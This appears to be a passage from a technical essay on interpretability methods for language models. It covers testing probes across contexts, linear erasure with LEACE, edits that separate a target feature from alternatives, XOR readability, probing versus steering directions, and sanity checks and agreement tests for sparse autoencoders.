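The target may be the product of a feature the model learned instead and some context variable. If so, a linear probe can read the target when the context is constant, as happened with disc colour when Nanda trained separate probes on odd and even moves. To check for this, a researcher sorts the inputs by a suspected context variable, trains a linear probe on each group, and tests both probes on new inputs from both groups. If the target is such a product, each probe works in its own group and is wrong nearly every time in the other, because the two probes learn opposite directions.

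Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this pattern in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". After a short exchange about it being "opposite day", the probe scored the false answers higher than the true ones. They suggest that the probe had instead learned to detect the answer the model is expected to give, which normally matches the truth.

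They then trained a probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a truth direction that worked on both. But answers also reversed along this new direction when they replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness, or one in which it called itself a god, and asked questions on those topics. Answers to general questions mostly did not reverse. A direction that works in every context a researcher has tried may therefore still represent something other than the intended feature.

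Testing each probe in the other context is safer than comparing the probes' directions by their cosine. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports the direction that most promotes a given concept in each of eight neutral contexts. In most of the models, the directions for one concept had cosines below 0.2 with each other. These directions are for changing the output, not for reading a variable, but they show that a low cosine between contexts is not unusual. A cosine near −1 is much harder to explain without a product. When groups are small, only a probe's accuracy on new inputs is informative, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on 1,000 inputs.

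When the directions reverse, the variable that the probes decode within each group may be the alternative feature. The next step is to train a single linear probe for that variable on all inputs. This probe must succeed if the second explanation is right, but it can also succeed under the others. Failing to find an alternative proves little, because researchers can test only the candidates they think of. Good candidates are usually variables that are more useful than the target for the model's training task.

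### Erasing the alternative

A more direct test removes the alternative from the activations and retrains the nonlinear probe for the target. *LEACE* (2023) provides the standard way to remove a variable linearly. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Its formula makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

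x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the variable doesn't correlate with any coordinate, P is zero and x′ equals x. Erasing the target itself therefore leaves the activations unchanged when its classes already have equal averages.

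Two artificial models show what the test can do. Every input has two independent properties, r and s, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the target is their product, c = r·s. The first model stores r and s along two perpendicular directions. The second stores r along one direction and c in a separate plane, as a point at a random angle whose distance from the origin is 2 when c = +1 and 1 when c = −1. The linear probes use logistic regression and are retrained from scratch after each erasure.

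| Accuracy | Stores r and s | Stores r, and c as a length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for c | 50% | 50% |
| Linear probe for c, only inputs with s = +1 | 100% | 100% |
| Nonlinear probe for c | 100% | 100% |
| Nonlinear probe for c after erasing c | 100% | 100% |
| Nonlinear probe for c after erasing r | 50% | 100% |

The two models differ only in the last row. Fixing the context leads to the wrong conclusion about the second model, because c equals r whenever s is +1, and the linear probe reads r. This test would miss that the model also has a nonlinear code for c.

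However, the drop to 50% depends on r and s being independent. If they agree on three quarters of inputs, erasing r from the first model sets r's coordinate to zero and changes the other from s to s − r/2. The result is ±0.5 when r and s agree and ±1.5 when they differ, so a nonlinear probe can still recover c perfectly, and the first model appears to have a nonlinear code.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this problem. If two yes/no variables are associated, linearly erasing one across all inputs leaves it linearly readable within groups defined by the other, unless the erasure also destroys the other's linear signal. They found this leftover signal in all four vision models they tested on pairs of facial attributes. They also point out that, by construction, a linear probe scores at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, so that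 score is not evidence about new data. Researchers can avoid the leftover signal by balancing the data or by erasing both variables together.

Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear traces. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that after linear removal of a material's chemical composition in models of atoms and molecules, a linear probe explained none of the variance in average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method, still explained 68 to 95%. If erasing r left similar traces, a probe could use them to rebuild r and then compute c.

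One control for both problems is to train a nonlinear probe for r after erasing r. If this probe still recovers r, high accuracy on c doesn't show how the model stores c. Even if it can't recover r, the probe for c may be computing c from the words of the input, which is the fourth explanation.

A partial drop in probe accuracy is also ambiguous. Suppose a researcher erases a feature that shares a plane with the length code, such as whether the horizontal coordinate is positive. This leaves only the vertical coordinate, so the best nonlinear probe for c falls from 100% to 83%, even though the model never computed c from the erased feature.

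### Edits that separate the target from the alternative

Erasure tests only what the activation contains. To find out which variable the model uses, a researcher can make an edit for which the target and the alternative imply different outputs. In the first artificial model, reversing s alone reverses c and leaves r unchanged, so the output should change if later layers use c and stay the same if they use r.

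*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) applies this idea to how language models retrieve one of several linked items in a text. A model could find the item by its position, by the word linked to it, or by a direct pointer to it. The researchers built pairs of inputs for which the same swap leads to a different output under each mechanism, and found that models use a mixture of all three. This design couldn't distinguish a pointer to the answer from the answer itself, so they needed a further experiment to tell the two apart.

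An edit can mislead in either direction. If later layers combine r and s to compute c, reversing s will change the output even though c isn't a feature at the edited layer. Later layers may also respond to a change in s by updating r, as Othello-GPT did when Baldwin changed whose turn it was. Editing c directly would avoid this, but it requires a nonlinear map, which may produce the expected output by itself.

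### What later weights read

Without making any edit, the researcher can inspect the next layer's weights and compare the directions that its neurons and attention heads read with the direction of the alternative. Under the second explanation, some of them should read r much more strongly than they read a random direction. The comparison with random directions matters because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every neuron's input weights overlap slightly with any given direction. A length code would need neurons that decode the length. If some neurons read both r and s and compute their product, the target becomes a feature one layer later.

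A researcher can also divide the activation into the part that the model's own output weights read and the part that they don't. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies this test to models that recognise emotions in speech. Probes could also read the emotion from the second part. Swapping the first part between recordings changed the answer more often than a random swap in all ten conditions, by 2 to 36 percentage points. Swapping selected information from the second part never added more than about 2 points. This second swap shifted the scores towards the other recording's emotion, but rarely by enough to change the answer. The information could reach the output but had very little influence on it, which falls somewhere between the first and third explanations.

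### Untrained networks

Running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights tests the fourth explanation. If the probe succeeds there too, its accuracy on the trained model is little evidence of what training produced. This applies even to linear probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a random network. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

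They therefore also predicted the activations from the variables, not just the variables from the activations. In a wide network trained with a penalty on large weights, the two variables explained over 99% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 20% in the random network. In a language model, thousands of features share the variance, so a low score on this reverse test can't show that a variable is unimportant. Kutluozen and colleagues add that a variable stored faithfully along a curve also scores low.

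Failure on an untrained network proves less than success, since the nonlinear probe for disc colour in Othello also failed there.

### XORs of unrelated features

The XOR of two yes/no properties is true when exactly one of them is true. If the properties are written as r and s, each ±1, their XOR is −rs, so disc colour in Othello is an XOR. If a model stores only the two properties and all four combinations of their values are equally common, a linear probe for their XOR can reach at most 75% accuracy.

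Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tried to disprove the claim that language models make XORs linearly readable even when they have no obvious use for them. The test used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". A model has no apparent reason to track whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, yet linear probes on Llama 2 13B read this XOR almost perfectly, as they did every other XOR that Marks tried. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, "Alice" and "not" were still readable separately, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. The effect therefore depends on something the model learned.

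Replies to the post were mixed. One reader tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews in another model, and the probe reached only 75% accuracy. Another reported that probe accuracy on Pythia 70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at one stage of training. A third objected that some of Marks's probes scored well below 50%. Marks attributed this to the small dataset, because splitting it had made the training and test sets slightly dependent, and repeated the experiment with 10,000 new inputs to check that explanation.

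The simplest explanation is interference. Suppose the model computes A slightly differently when B is present, perhaps because some attention heads process both. The activation then contains a small term that appears only when A and B are both true. Since XOR = A + B − 2AB, a linear probe can compute the XOR from A, B and that term. If so, the XOR should account for little of the variance. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the seventh. Alternatively, models may compute many combinations early in case later layers need them.

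These results make linear readability weaker evidence that the model learned an alternative feature, since a probe can read a variable that the model has no apparent reason to compute. They also complicate comparisons between contexts. Suppose a model stores A and the XOR of A and B along perpendicular directions with equal strength. A probe for A trained where B is false learns the sum of the two directions, while one trained where B is true learns their difference. The sum and difference are perpendicular, so the two probes look unrelated even though A has its own direction. In practice, probes often carry over to new contexts, which suggests that basic features are usually much stronger than their XORs.

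### Readable directions that don't control behaviour

Several studies from 2026 tested whether models use the directions that probes find. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the direction for depth didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its opening one reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by one point. But other interventions suggested that the model does use the removed directions to determine which positions it attends to, so it may have had several ways to find the right bracket.

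A probe may also mix directions that the model uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to study a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the latents twice, once by how closely each aligns with the probe and once by how strongly each affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 16 of each ranking had only two latents in common. Removing 16 latents that ranked fairly high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%.

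Removing a direction can have the opposite of the expected effect. At one stage of training, a model with 160 million parameters did worse than chance on prompts where a name appears twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that a linear probe could detect whether the name had appeared before. Removing the probe's direction made the model worse, although it should have helped if that direction were causing the errors. Removing random directions made little difference.

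Adding a direction has also often failed. People's willingness to take risks after a loss depends on whether the loss is settled or they could still win the money back. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates settled from open outcomes, including in new prompts. When they steered the model along this direction as it chose how much to bet, the median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. But steering also barely changed whether the model classified an outcome as settled, which suggests that it barely changed the concept itself. The null result on betting is therefore weak evidence that the concept has no influence on risk-taking.

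In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested Pythia models of six sizes at eight stages of training. Linear probes read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and made the answers worse in four of the other five. Xun concludes that models represent a variable before they learn to use it.

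A simpler explanation is that the best direction for reading a variable is often a poor one for changing it. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), the direction (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, but adding it to an activation increases "cat" by two units and decreases "happy" by one.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three models, using a family of directions

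w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. A small λ gives a direction that separates the classes well, and a large one gives the mean difference Δμ. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to the mean difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Xun steered along the probe's direction, so those null results are weak evidence that the models don't use the variable. Walsh and Barkett had used the mean difference, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

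Some readable directions do control behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction for language identity reliably changed the language several models wrote in, although removing it didn't completely erase the information. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps could recover which category a concept belongs to in all four models tested. The same directions influenced the output fairly strongly in two Llama models but only weakly in Qwen3 14B, so how much a model uses a readable direction evidently varies, even for the same concept and method.

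### Is there one list of features?

Asking whether a model stores the target or an alternative assumes that one of them is the real feature. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that a model's features needn't form a single list that can be used to rebuild its activations, because the same activation may have different descriptions in different circuits (groups of components that together do one job).

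In Bushnaq's example, a model has directions for a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space. The same space has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a particular mixture of them. One circuit reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and another reads the furriness direction to predict an allergic reaction. Both kinds of feature are linear. But the animal features alone sum to the activation, and so do the attribute features, so adding all 1,050 gives twice the activation. Halving every feature's strength would correct the sum, but the strengths would no longer match the values that the circuits read.

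One objection is that only the attributes are basic, since an elephant here is nothing more than its attributes. Bushnaq replies that describing the model only by attributes would turn a simple lookup for "elephant" into 50 separate connections. This seems right as a point about explanation, but the example is hypothetical, so it shows only that a single list of features needn't exist. If real models work this way, a target could be a feature for one circuit while another reads the alternative, and the tests would have to specify which circuit they are about.

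Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view and derive predictions that could refute it. If activations are sparse sums of "atomic" features, SAEs of increasing size should recover those features roughly in order of frequency. SAEs trained on different texts should therefore share the features that are frequent in both. In two text-embedding models, 26 to 59% of features matched between SAEs trained on different collections. For principal components, the match rate was usually 0% and never more than 15%. They also predict that a broad feature that splits into narrower ones as an SAE grows will return once the SAE is large enough to hold both. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, recovery at every level was best at the two largest SAE sizes.

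These tests are harder to pass by accident than the usual ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions, such as ones whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, against 0.72. Good scores on these measures therefore don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. Agreement between separately trained SAEs is better evidence, because random directions would almost never match.

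Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. A rare feature can therefore be missing from an SAE even when it has its own direction.

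However, agreement between SAEs wouldn't answer Bushnaq's question. If each text mentions one animal, an SAE can represent that animal with a single latent, whereas representing it by its attributes would take up to 50. SAEs trained to be sparse could therefore all learn the same animal latents and still leave out the attributes that other circuits use.
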